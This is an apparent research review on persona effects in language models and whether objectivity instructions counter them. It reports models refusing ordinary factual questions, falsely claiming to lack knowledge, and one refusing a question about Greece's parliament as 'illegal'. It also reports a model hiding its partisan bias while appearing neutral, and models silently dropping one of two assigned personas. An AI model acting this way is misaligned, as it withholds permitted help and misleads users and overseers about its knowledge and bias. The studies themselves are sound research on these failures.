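The user's attitude mattered more than their occupation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 31.5% of the short factual questions correctly with no persona and 31.4% with an unrelated one. Accuracy fell to 16.0% when the self-description suggested a sceptic, such as a historian who accepts no claim without primary sources, and to 14.5% when it suggested a credulous user, such as someone who believes whatever Wikipedia says. The model was given the same instruction to be objective with all of these personas, yet its accuracy roughly halved for the sceptical and credulous users. Akpinar and colleagues did not test those two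 kinds of persona without the instruction, so it may have prevented an even larger loss.

One possible explanation is that a shipbroker's job is plainly irrelevant to a trivia question, while a user's attitude to evidence looks like a reason to answer differently. The instruction did not specify which information to ignore. Claude 3 Sonnet often lectured credulous users on critical thinking instead of answering their questions.

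On 868 of the 2,000 questions where an unrelated persona changed the result, the model claimed to lack knowledge that it had shown without the persona. It refused 206 because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and 65 on ethical grounds. One model declined to help with illegal activities when a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece). These categories overlap, and because the sample contains only questions where the result changed, the counts do not show how common such failures are overall.

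Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from not answering. A request for accuracy does not prevent a model from declining to answer, and may even be used to justify it. When a Colombian swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, one model replied that it was "an AI assistant focused on providing factual information" and had no relevant knowledge. The quoted phrase closely resembles the objectivity instruction.

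An operator could also forbid refusals, but results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that this helps only somewhat. A stronger instruction, which said that refusing was not acceptable, cut the disability gap from 44% to 26%. It cut the religious gap only from 53% to 46%, even though about half of the errors under the religious persona were refusals.

### Ignoring a name or a favourite colour

Some facts about a persona should have no bearing on a maths problem. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this by assigning personas to nine open models with sentences such as "Your name is Gustavo" and "Your favorite color is green". The tests covered 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge.

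For each task they compared the worst result under any irrelevant persona with the result under no persona:

Robustness = min over p of [M(p) − M(no persona)]

Here M is the score on the task, and p ranges over either the twelve names or the six colours. If a model scores 70% with no persona and between 66% and 71% with the names, its robustness is −4 points. A perfectly robust model would have a robustness of 0.

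The largest drops were almost 30 points. Depending on the model and on whether the persona had a name or a colour, the effect was statistically significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, and usually harmful. The lower end of that range may be partly chance, because the worst of twelve names will sometimes look bad even if names have no effect. But in a separate regression that did not pick out the worst case, names and colours also lowered scores. Larger models were not significantly more robust.

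Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **Instruction.** The prompt tells the model to use the persona's specialist knowledge, to match its level of knowledge, and not to let attributes irrelevant to the task affect its reasoning or the quality of its output.
- **Refine.** The model first answers with no persona. A second prompt contains that answer and asks the model to revise it in the persona, without mentioning the original.
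- **Refine and instruction.** The model revises its first answer in the persona while following the same constraints.

Across the nine models as a group, the remedies did not improve robustness, and they weakened the benefit of expert personas. Smaller models did worse with the added text, but in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the remedies moved robustness closer to zero and preserved the benefit.

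Two models are weak evidence for a rule about size, though the pattern fits the Claude results, where the more capable model gained more from the same instruction. But Llama-3.1-70B also had more room to improve, because colours initially affected its scores in 59% of tasks, one of the highest rates.

The instruction is also an imperfect test of objectivity. Two of its three constraints require the model to follow the persona, and only one requires it to ignore irrelevant details, so these results don't show how well that last constraint works by itself.

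In the refining method, the model produces its first answer before the persona enters the prompt, and the researchers suggest that this answer then acts as an anchor. However, scores also varied less with the persona's expertise or education. The method would therefore suit an operator who wants correct answers in a character's voice, but not one who wants the model to portray a schoolchild realistically.

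### Asking for accuracy on political questions

None of these results concern opinions, where personas have their largest effects. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants, have long asked people to be accurate about politics. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four such experiments on ten models, mostly without personas, in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*.

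Two of the four experiments explicitly tried to make people aim for accuracy. In the first, American participants read about a 2007 energy law. Some learned they would have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to strengthen party loyalty. Others learned they would have to justify their opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The second presented politicised claims about fracking and carbon nanotubes and, in one condition, added a prompt to be accurate. The remaining two experiments did not ask for accuracy and treated the absence of partisan cues as the accuracy condition.

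The models' responses did not closely resemble people's. The researchers compared average opinions across the conditions using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The highest value for any model in any of the four experiments was 0.53, and most were far lower.

Personas were tested only in a rerun of the fracking and nanotubes experiment, on some of the models. Each persona combined ten attributes, including age, party, ideology and interest in politics. The personas changed the models' answers, but the correlations with human results were all below 0.24 and none was significant.

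This doesn't show that the models were objective, because a model can be biased in ways that don't resemble human bias. The rerun included both political profiles and a request for accuracy, so it comes close to the test needed. But Pate and colleagues report how well the models matched people, not how far apart Democratic and Republican profiles were with and without the request. In the version without personas, the models supported the technologies in nearly every condition, so there was little disagreement for a request for accuracy to reduce.

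The experiments did show that such wording can affect whether a model answers at all. On the energy law, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave no opinion when the prompt contained no motivation of either kind. Claude 3 Haiku failed to respond only when the prompt stressed party affiliation. Any test of an objectivity instruction has to count these non-answers, because if the instruction makes one persona decline the most divisive questions, the gap between the personas' remaining answers can shrink even though the opinions behind them haven't changed.

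### Impartiality as part of the role

Some roles come with a duty to be fair. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They told the model acting as a judge that it was "obliged to make an impartial decision". They told the one acting as the prosecutor to determine the truth and consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. They asked the one acting as the defence lawyer for arguments that supported the client.

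The researchers measured slant in the criminal cases by taking the share of points favourable to the defence that a summary included and subtracting the share of unfavourable points it included. A score of zero means the summary included equal shares of both. Two other models scored the summaries.

The prosecutor's summaries were close to balanced on the facts of the case (0.001 and 0.019 from the two scoring models) but leaned against the defence on the court's legal reasoning (−0.093 and −0.105). Summaries with no role also leaned against the defence on the legal reasoning, about half as far (−0.044 and −0.061). The prosecutor role therefore seems to have added a slant of about 5 percentage points despite the instruction to consider both sides.

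Cho and colleagues conclude that summaries favour the assigned role even when the prompt asks for balance. Their results support this only weakly, because the extra slant is about as large as the variation between different ways of scoring it. Summaries written in the role of the judge, who is meant to be impartial, also leaned against the defence, at −0.071 and −0.097. Some of that may be legitimate, since the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and a good summary has to explain why. Most importantly, every version of the prosecutor's prompt asked for balance, so we can't tell how much of the slant the request removed, if any.

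### What recent models add

Few studies from 2026 test current models with both an assigned persona and an explicit instruction to be objective, apart from experiments that tell AI data analysts to be rigorous. Several studies use similar setups. For example, Fu and colleagues combined an assigned political persona with a politically identified user, and Ren and colleagues studied simulated users who say they have no preference.

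In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers gave a model a party identity, told it never to mention that identity, and asked for reasoning that appeared neutral. The model stopped mentioning its politics altogether, but its answers remained biased, so checking the written reasoning for signs of partisanship would not have revealed the problem. Asking a model to appear neutral differs from asking it to be objective, but an operator may not be able to tell from the output whether the model is objective or only appears neutral.

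Current models still respond to personas even when the evidence stays the same. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which one AI agent chairs a discussion and decides on treatment. They replayed identical reports on 20 patients with a spinal condition and changed only the personas of the chair and its deputy. An autocratic chair decided to operate immediately in 93% of runs and an avoidant chair in 2%, compared with 57% when the chair had no persona. Nearly all decisions still included surgery at some point, so the personas mainly changed its timing.

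Part of that gap arises because the autocratic persona included an explicit rule to decide quickly. When the prompts described only personality traits, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant persona kept 76%. No chair in the experiment had both a persona and an instruction to be impartial. Adding one would be simple because the case reports are already fixed.

The study also shows that consistency is a poor check on objectivity. Three repeated runs reached the same decision in 50% of cases without a persona, and in 85% to 90% with the autocratic or avoidant persona. Bai and colleagues found that chance alone would produce about this much agreement once a chair nearly always makes the same choice. An operator who reran the autocratic chair and got the same answer each time might wrongly conclude that it was reliable.

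Two other studies test conflicting instructions, but neither tests a persona against a request for objectivity. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) puts two opposed personas in one system prompt and gives them equal standing. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, under a strict formatting rule that banned commas. With no persona, it returned only the expression. With an analyst persona, it added a professional explanation that contained commas. This is only one illustrative case, but it shows that a role can override even an instruction that is easy to check, and "be objective" is much harder to check than a ban on commas.

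The table compares the experiments that included some kind of corrective instruction.

| Study | Who held the persona | Corrective instruction | What was measured | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | The model | Avoid stereotypes, or treat the role as equally competent | Gap in test scores between two personas | Nearly 80% with the instruction on stereotypes; 56% or 112% with the one on competence |
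| Akpinar and colleagues | The user | Be an objective, accurate assistant | Change in accuracy from no persona | 1% to 65% in the four reported comparisons |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | The model | Ignore irrelevant attributes, revise a no-persona answer, or both | Worst drop in score from a name or colour | No improvement across nine models; smaller drops in the two largest |
| Pate and colleagues | The model, in one rerun | Aim for accuracy | Match with human opinions | Unknown; no persona gap reported |
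| Cho and colleagues | The model | Be impartial, or consider both sides | Slant of legal summaries | Unknown; no version without the instruction |
| *Biases in the Blind Spot* | The model | Hide the identity and appear neutral | Political bias and mentions of the identity | Bias persisted; mentions fell to zero |

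## Why can a model report neutrality and still not act on it?

A language model can correctly report that a person has no preference and then choose for that person as if they had one. Ren and colleagues found that a definite preference in the prompt stops an unrelated part of a persona from affecting a choice, while a statement of "no preference" usually does not. They call this the neutrality gap. It may help explain why a request for objectivity often leaves some of a persona's influence in place, since neither "no preference" nor "be objective" favours a particular answer.

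### A definite preference compared with none

In the phone-case example, the model chooses between vivid tangerine and muted pewter for a risk-seeking user, who prefers variable outcomes to stable ones of the same expected value, and for a risk-averse user, who prefers the reverse. The researchers compare the two users under three conditions:

- **Unstated.** The prompt contains nothing about colour.
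- **Definite preference.** The prompt adds "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes", or the opposite.
- **Declared neutrality.** The prompt adds "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation."

Sensitivity to the persona, S, is the total variation distance between the distributions of the model's choices for the two users. An S above 0.15 counts as a shift. A shift in the unstated condition is not an error, since the prompt did not specify a colour.

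The main test used 477 scenarios and five open-weight models, whose public parameters let researchers examine and alter their internal workings. Depending on the model, 0% to 3.6% of scenarios shifted with a strong definite preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% with declared neutrality.

The prompts might have inflated the second range. For four of the five models, they also included a sentence calling the description "directly relevant to this question", which could encourage a model to use the persona. But the range was still 45% to 72% without any added instruction. Fewer scenarios shifted, at most 13%, when the user only "somewhat" preferred the vivid or audible option.

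The 477 scenarios reuse just 40 question texts, so the researchers also wrote 160 new questions. The table shows the share of the new questions on which each model's choices shifted.

| Model | Unstated | Definite preference | Declared neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 0% | 51% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 76% | 0.3% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79% | 0% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 93% | 0% | 79% |
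| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 0% | 67% |

For Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5, declaring neutrality was no better than leaving the preference out. The results also depended on the subject. All five models shifted on all 40 questions about vivid and muted colours. On the 40 questions about red and blue of equal saturation, Gemma 2 shifted on 39 and OLMo 2 on none.

The link between risk and bright colours seems to come from associations learned in pre-training. The pattern of shifts in a model before post-training accounted for 62% to 81% of the variation in the same model afterwards, across six pairs of similar size. Style choices also shifted about as much as with the ordinary label when the prompt left out the word "risk" and described a made-up trait, "DAX-7", through examples of people choosing variable outcomes.

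The models' choices may be reasonable if the goal is to simulate one person. A user with no colour preference still has to take one of the cases, and letting a taste for risk break the tie is consistent with the neutrality statement. But this is a problem for a researcher who changes only the attitude to risk and wants to know what that change does.

### An irrelevant colour in an investment decision

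To show the practical consequences, Ren and colleagues had the models choose between two investment funds, one with more volatile returns than the other. They told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. They measured the effect of risk attitude as the probability of choosing the volatile fund for a risk-seeking user minus the probability of choosing it for a risk-averse one.

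The average effect was 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, and 69.5 when the colours were swapped. The brochure colour, an irrelevant detail, therefore changed the estimate by 25.5 points. The risk-seeking persona probably makes the vivid option more attractive, so colour adds to the effect in the first arrangement and reduces it in the second.

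The models differed widely around this average. The gap was 54 points for OLMo 2, 50 for Qwen3 and 26 for Gemma 2, but close to zero for the other two. Explicitly telling the models to ignore the brochure colour lowered the average only to 17.9 points and barely changed the result for OLMo 2. Averaging over the two arrangements did not fully correct the problem either, since it gave an effect of 82 points, compared with 98 when the brochures had no colours.

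The models could report the relevant facts correctly. They identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, and Qwen3 and Gemma 2 reported the user's neutrality about colour with at least 97% accuracy.

### Accurate reports and shifting choices

A separate experiment compared reports and choices directly. The models received a description of a user and a pair of options. They were then asked either what the description indicated about the user's preference, with "indifferent" and "not stated" among the possible answers, or which option the user would choose.

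In 515 of 800 comparisons, the model gave the correct report at least 90% probability, but its choice still shifted with the persona. In another 262, the report was accurate and the choice was stable. The choice was never stable when the report was inaccurate. These results suggest that registering the neutrality statement may be necessary for a stable choice but is far from sufficient.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly. It compared 25 models' agreement with statements about their own dispositions to their behaviour in matching scenarios. The gap between reporting neutrality and acting on it is more surprising, because the model only has to apply a fact written in its prompt.

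### Where the persona enters

To find out how the persona reaches the choice, the researchers intervened on attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in dozens of successive layers. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of earlier token i, the information it can pass on, and aᵢ is the weight given to that value. The weight depends on how well the earlier token's key, a kind of label, matches the later token's query, a kind of search term. Each layer has many attention heads, which perform this calculation in parallel with different weights and values.

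Each token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the vectors for the user's description are the same whether a report question or a choice question follows. Accurate reports show that those vectors contain the user's neutrality. That leaves two main ways the persona could affect the choice. The vectors for the neutrality statement might also include information about risk from the sentence before it, or the vectors for the options and the final question might get that information directly from the description of risk.

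The researchers blocked each route in turn. When the neutrality statement could not draw on the risk description, the effect on sensitivity varied from a 31% reduction to a 128% increase. Sensitivity fell by 72.1% to 87.8% in all five models when the options and the question could not draw on the risk description, while reports of neutrality stayed at least 97.7% accurate. Blocking randomly chosen attention heads had weak or inconsistent effects.

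The timing of the persona's effect fits this result. Before the options appear, the change that the persona makes to the model's vectors is almost unrelated to the choice between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction). On the questions about vivid and muted colours, the similarity rises to between 0.64 and 0.95 once the model has processed the options. In effect, the model uses the persona again when it compares them.

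Blocking this route is not a usable fix, because the model also needs it for questions where risk should matter, such as choosing between a variable and a stable sales region. The researchers ranked the attention heads by how much they carried the persona into the choice, then blocked more and more of them. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Share of heads blocked | Sensitivity on unrelated choices | Intended persona effect kept |
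|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.23 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 71% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 52% |
| All | 0.07 | 3% |

### Why a definite preference works

A definite preference could work by diverting attention from the persona, or by giving the model a stronger reason to pick one option. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped parts of the calculation between a prompt with a definite preference and one with declared neutrality. Giving the neutral prompt only the attention weights from the other prompt changed sensitivity by −36% to +36%. Giving it only the values cut sensitivity by 87.3% to 99.3%. The definite preference therefore works mainly through the information it supplies, and much less by changing the model's attention to the persona.

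The arithmetic shows why this is enough. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two options. Let b be the part of the log-odds that is the same for both users, and p the persona's push, which raises the log-odds for one user and lowers them for the other. Then:

S = |σ(b + p) − σ(b − p)|, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ, which converts log-odds into a probability, is steep near zero and almost flat at the extremes. In the Mistral model, under declared neutrality, b averaged 1.84 and the magnitude of p averaged 1.48. These values give probabilities of about 97% and 59%, so S is about 0.38. With a strong preference for the muted or quiet option, b averaged 6.02 and the magnitude of p only 0.16, so both probabilities are above 99.7%.

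The preference weakened the persona's push, but S would have been low even without that effect. When the prompt didn't mention the second preference, p averaged 3.01, and combining that push with a b of 6.02 would still give an S of only about 0.05. A statement of "no preference" adds almost nothing to b, so even a moderate push can determine the answer.

The same formula shows how strong default leanings towards particular options can make a model look neutral. Qwen2.5 had the lowest sensitivity of the five models under declared neutrality, but its strong default leanings held its probabilities near 0 or 1, where the persona had little room to move them. Some of the interventions that weakened those leanings increased its sensitivity.

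Stating a definite preference can also have unwanted effects. Telling Qwen3 that the user preferred muted colours or quiet feedback reduced the persona's intended effect to 82% of its original size. A preference for muted colours also made the models less likely to choose the variable sales region, so the unwanted association works in both directions.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a parallel case, in which a model is told not to produce something. Attention to the instruction was nearly the same whether the model obeyed or not, so an operator could not have detected a failure by checking it. The paper warns that attention weights show where information flows, not how the model uses it.

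### Rewordings and edits that failed

Replacing the phrase "no consistent leaning" did not fix the problem. Ren and colleagues tried three alternatives on Qwen3 and Mistral, including a statement that the user was indifferent between the two kinds of finish. Average sensitivity on the colour questions stayed between 0.62 and 0.94 across all four wordings. Adding a rule that the user takes whichever option comes first lowered it to 0.49 and 0.28, still well above the threshold. Even with detailed life stories for the users, 41% to 71% of scenarios still shifted.

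Letting the model answer "indifferent" helped in many cases, but Gemma 2 shifted as much as before on colour. OLMo 2 became stable on colour, but it also stopped responding to the persona even where it should have responded, keeping only 13% of the intended effect in one test.

The researchers also tested instructions about scope on two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. They counted an instruction as successful if it removed at least 70% of the unwanted influence and kept at least 60% of the intended effect. Telling the models not to let the disposition affect unrelated choices succeeded in 5 of 31 cases. Saying that the disposition applied only to decisions about risk or money succeeded in 13. Combining that limit with a default of "ordinary, understated, mainstream preferences" succeeded in 23.

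The default works by giving the model something to choose, so it replaces neutrality with a mild preference. It also wears off or fails early in some conversations. In a ten-turn test of eight commercial models, a similar instruction kept the influence low throughout in only three of the models.

Editing the models' internal vectors worked better for ratings than for choices between two options. The researchers identified the directions that carried the persona's unwanted influence, removed any overlap with the directions that carried its intended effect, and erased what remained of the unwanted directions from the vectors. When the models rated options on a seven-point scale, this removed 56% to 86% of the unwanted shift and kept 86% to 99% of the intended one. When they chose between two options, it removed only 13% to 31% of the unwanted shift. A fixed edit misses much of the influence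 on these choices because each pair of options differs in its own way, whereas a rating scale has the same two ends for every question. The researchers tested these edits on prompts with no neutrality statement.

Information that can be read from one part of a model isn't necessarily used there. In Mistral, a simple classifier could tell from one token's vector whether the prompt stated a definite preference, stated neutrality, or stated neither, with 99.6% accuracy on the development data. But replacing that vector with one from a prompt with the opposite preference did not change the answers.

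Naming the deciding attribute worked much better. When the prompt told the model to follow the user's stated colour preference and specified that risk was irrelevant, sensitivity fell to 0.003 or less in simple cases. But every user in that test had a definite colour preference, so the result does not show that a rule can preserve neutrality.

### Stored preferences that do not apply

A related failure occurs with user personas. Suppose an assistant has stored a user's preference for jokes and emoji, and the user asks for a letter to the tax office. The assistant should not apply that preference to the letter. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) examines such cases in four open-weight models, plus versions that write out their reasoning first.

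When the researchers asked only whether each preference applied, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the inapplicable ones on one benchmark. When they asked it to write the response, a second model scored the results 9.44 out of 10 for including those same preferences, where 10 is the worst score. The information was still present while Gemma was preparing to answer, since a simple classifier could distinguish applicable from inapplicable preferences using Gemma's internal vectors.

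The researchers then asked the models to decide whether each preference applied and to write the response in the same reply. The decisions got worse. Ministral 3 8B correctly rejected 84% of the inapplicable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to respond. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, models erred more often by following a wrong decision than by ignoring a correct one.

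To see what had changed, Jang and colleagues computed a score for each decision:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

Adding the instruction to answer raised this score before the model had written any of the answer. For Ministral 3 8B on the same benchmark, the score rose by 3.03 on average, enough to raise a 10% chance of applying a preference to about 70%. When the second step was only to print a fixed sentence, the score hardly rose, and in some cases it fell.

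The scores for applicable preferences rose too, so the models could still tell the two kinds apart about as well as before. The change in this ability was within the margin of error in 11 of the 12 combinations, though nine of the changes were negative, so a small loss is possible. Subtracting the average increase from Ministral's scores raised its correct rejections from 15% to 71% on the test portion of the benchmark, which suggests that the increase causes the errors.

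Some of the shift comes from the wording of the request. In Ministral 3 14B, the original instruction to answer produced an average increase of 1.51, while a shorter version without the words "apply" and "suppress" produced an average increase of 0.89. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning budget from low to high made little difference to how often it included inapplicable preferences.

This mechanism differs from the neutrality gap. In the phone-case experiments, a particular trait pulls the choice in a particular direction, whereas in the personalization experiments, answering makes the model more likely to use any stored preference. In both, the model can make the right judgement when asked for it separately, but that judgement does not control its output.

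### From "no preference" to "be objective"

An assigned persona might work the same way. In the job-training example, a model playing the convinced economist could register the instruction to be objective and still draw on the conviction when it compares "supported" with "not supported". The instruction favours neither verdict, so it would not offset the conviction's influence.

This account predicts that objectivity instructions work best when the question itself supplies a strong answer. Some of the factual results fit this prediction. In Akpinar and colleagues' tests, an objectivity instruction made Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost immune to irrelevant user personas, possibly because a known fact outweighed the persona, as a definite preference does. But the instruction did not prevent large losses with sceptical and credulous users, even though those questions also had right answers, so knowing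 the answer is evidently not always enough.

This account may not apply to assigned personas, because the neutrality experiments used simulated users, whose traits the model was supposed to take into account. Also, "be objective" is a command about the model's own conduct rather than a description like "The user has no preference", and post-training may have taught the model specific ways of obeying that command. The prohibitions and the instruction to ignore brochure colours are closer to an objectivity instruction, and they often failed, but they also concerned choices made on behalf of someone else.

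The choice of models and tasks also limits these findings. The attention experiments required open-weight models, and those used had 24 to 32 billion parameters and were much less capable than the strongest current systems. The experiments also measured only the probabilities of very short answers. The commercial models showed the unwanted associations when the prompt left a preference unstated, but the researchers did not run the full neutrality test on them. A model writing a long report as an analyst has more opportunities both to correct itself and to draw on its persona.

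Two studies of the internal workings of other models are compatible with the idea that attention carries information about the persona to the answer, but neither tested what happens when the prompt also asks for objectivity. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found that early layers build a representation of the persona's identity, which attention in the middle layers then uses. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a few attention heads had an outsized role in expressing personality traits in a Qwen and a Llama model.

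*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) suggests that irrelevant text placed before a factual question can affect the answer by a different, indirect route. Blocking the final token's direct attention to that text recovered little of the lost support for the correct answer. Replacing the output of a broad set of middle-layer attention heads with their output from a run without the text recovered 41% to 90% of it. An assigned persona at the top of a long prompt might affect answers in the same way.

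A direct test would give an open-weight model each of two opposed personas with an objectivity instruction, then repeat the blocking experiments. If the mechanism is the same, blocking information flow from the persona to the verdict should remove most of the difference between the two personas' verdicts, while blocking it from the persona to the objectivity instruction should have little effect. No published study appears to have run this test.

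## Which instruction wins when a role and a request for objectivity conflict?

Under OpenAI's published rules, which instruction wins depends mostly on who wrote each one. An operator's instruction outranks a user's, whether the operator sets a persona or demands objectivity. This ranking does not resolve the conflict when both instructions are in the same message. A test of opposed personas on small and mid-sized models suggests that in such cases they often follow one instruction without telling the user.

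### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. A model should follow every instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction or with a later message of the same rank.

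OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to OpenAI's own summary, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Objectivity remains the default. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that under the new edition the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

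Applied to personas, the ranking gives these results:

| Who assigns the persona | Who asks for objectivity | What should prevail in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nobody, so only OpenAI's default applies | The persona |
| Operator | User | The persona |
| User | Operator | Objectivity |
| User | The same user, in a later message | Objectivity |
| Operator | Operator, in the same system prompt | No ranking; the model has to work out what the operator wanted |

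The ranking matters only when the two instructions conflict. If a property firm tells a model to be a cheerful landlord called Bob, and a tenant asks for an objective summary of the notice period, the model can be both cheerful and accurate. OpenAI expects its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 edition covers this in more detail. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the plausible readings where it can and ask for clarification when it needs to.

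The role and objectivity do conflict in one of the 2025 examples. The operator tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI approves of a flat "No" followed by an argument, and treats an offer to present varying perspectives as a violation. It acknowledges that the user may not know about the operator's instruction, and warns operators that some forms of intentional deception breach its usage policies.

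The 2025 rule against lying is also a default, which an operator or user can override only explicitly. In another example, an operator tells a bot called Fred to deflect or lie if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of Fred replying that it isn't sure. A persona that only supplies a viewpoint doesn't tell the model to deflect or lie. If a user asks a model playing the opponent of affirmative action whether its answer was balanced, these rules seem to let it keep arguing one side but not claim to have presented both.

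Anthropic sets firmer limits on what a persona can hide. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets operators give Claude another name and personality, and change its default of being even-handed on contested political questions. But operators cannot make Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Claude may decline to reveal which company's model a product uses, but it should not deny being Claude, so Fred's answer would probably break Anthropic's rules. The honesty rules cover only sincere statements, so arguing a side or playing a part at the user's request does not count as lying.

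These documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports.

### A debate opponent and a landlord's chatbot

Suppose a student who has to defend rent control in a debate practises against a model told to oppose it. Halfway through, the student says, "Be objective, you have to admit the evidence is on my side." A model that gives in provides poor practice, because debaters say things like that to unsettle their opponents. OpenAI allows its models to invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user has no reasonable expectation that the figures are true. The same reasoning applies here, since the student has asked for one-sided arguments and knows that they are one-sided.

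After the debate, the student asks which of the opponent's statistics were real. The persona is still in the prompt, but the student now expects the truth and may repeat the figures in public.

Suppose a property firm's chat assistant has a landlord persona in its system prompt, and a tenant asks it for an objective view on whether to accept a rent increase. The tenant has never seen the prompt and may lose money by relying on the answer. If the tenant knows that the assistant represents the firm, the firm can fairly say that nobody expects a company's representative to argue the customer's case. That argument is much weaker if the assistant presents itself as a neutral adviser.

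OpenAI defends giving operators broad latitude partly by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will lose business to competitors. This argument works reasonably well for restrictions that users notice, such as a bot that refuses to discuss anything except plumbing. A slant is harder to notice, especially when the answer reads like ordinary advice, so operators are less likely to lose business over it.

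The opposite rule, under which any request for objectivity cancels the persona, would also cause trouble because users could end a mock examination or a negotiation exercise by typing two words, perhaps without meaning to. The right response depends mostly on whether the user knows about the role and whether the request is sincere, which a model often cannot determine. OpenAI notes that in applications built on its models, the model cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the operator.

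A model could resolve many of these conflicts by keeping to its role and disclosing that it is arguing one side, but models don't reliably volunteer this.

### Two personas of equal rank

*Silent Arbitration* tested what models do when the ranking doesn't determine which instruction wins. The researchers wrote system prompts that assigned two opposed personas without ranking them. The eight pairs included a conservative and a progressive, a risk-seeker and a risk-avoider, a buyer and a seller, and a "quantitative" explainer and a "plain" one. For each pair, five models answered 20 tasks where the response could favor either persona, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses. The researchers also asked the models directly whether the two personas were compatible. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, labelled the responses.

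| What the model received | Stated that both personas could not be satisfied | Mentioned only a tension | Mentioned no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about whether the personas are compatible | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| An ordinary task | 7% | 43% | 50% |

The models could therefore recognise the conflict, but half of their task responses did not mention it. This contrast somewhat overstates how much the models conceal, because a question about compatibility, unlike one about horse racing, invites discussion of conflict. Even so, those responses leave the user uninformed about the conflict. This resembles the neutrality gap, where models correctly reported that a user had no preference and then chose as if the user had one.

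In 45% of responses to the two-persona prompts, the model followed one persona and dropped the other. It offered a compromise in 30%, gave each persona its own part of the answer in 23%, and refused in 2%. On a five-point scale from one persona to the other, 35% of the compromises fell to one side of the midpoint. Together with the responses that followed one persona, these bring the share favouring one persona to about 55% of all responses.

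Neither persona in a pair had priority, yet some personas won much more often than others. When the models took a side in the market pair, they chose the buyer 34 percentage points more often, and 62% of compromises also leaned towards the buyer. The plain explainer nearly always beat the quantitative one. The researchers confirmed this without relying on the judge, by counting digits and statistical quantities. Answers written under both personas contained far fewer than answers written under the quantitative persona alone.

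How the prompt combined the personas also mattered. One version described a single person who fit both personas, another gave the two separately ("As A… As B…"), and a third blended their traits without naming either. Separate personas led to more divided answers, and blended traits led to more one-sided ones. The average total variation distance in response type was 0.283 between versions, compared with 0.032 between paraphrases of a single version. The order of the personas made little difference. If the same is true of objectivity instructions, moving "be objective" to the end of a system prompt will not do much, though nobody has tested that here.

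This experiment is only an approximate guide to how models handle a persona combined with a request for objectivity, because "progressive" and "conservative" are opposing positions, while "be objective" doesn't favour an opposing side. On the political pair, an impartial answer would probably sit near the middle of the scale. The compromises with a hidden lean are then the most worrying result, because an operator who looked for signs of balance would find those signs. The models were also fairly weak, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They varied widely in how often they raised the conflict unprompted, with Llama almost never doing so and Gemini doing so most often.

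### A role against a rule that a program can check

The example of the analyst whose added explanation broke a ban on commas comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, which also measured how common such failures are. The researchers found real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and then made a substantial request. They rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without, and added the same rules to both, such as word counts, forbidden words, the number of sections and a fixed closing phrase. They then extended each pair into a conversation of three to five turns with a simulated user.

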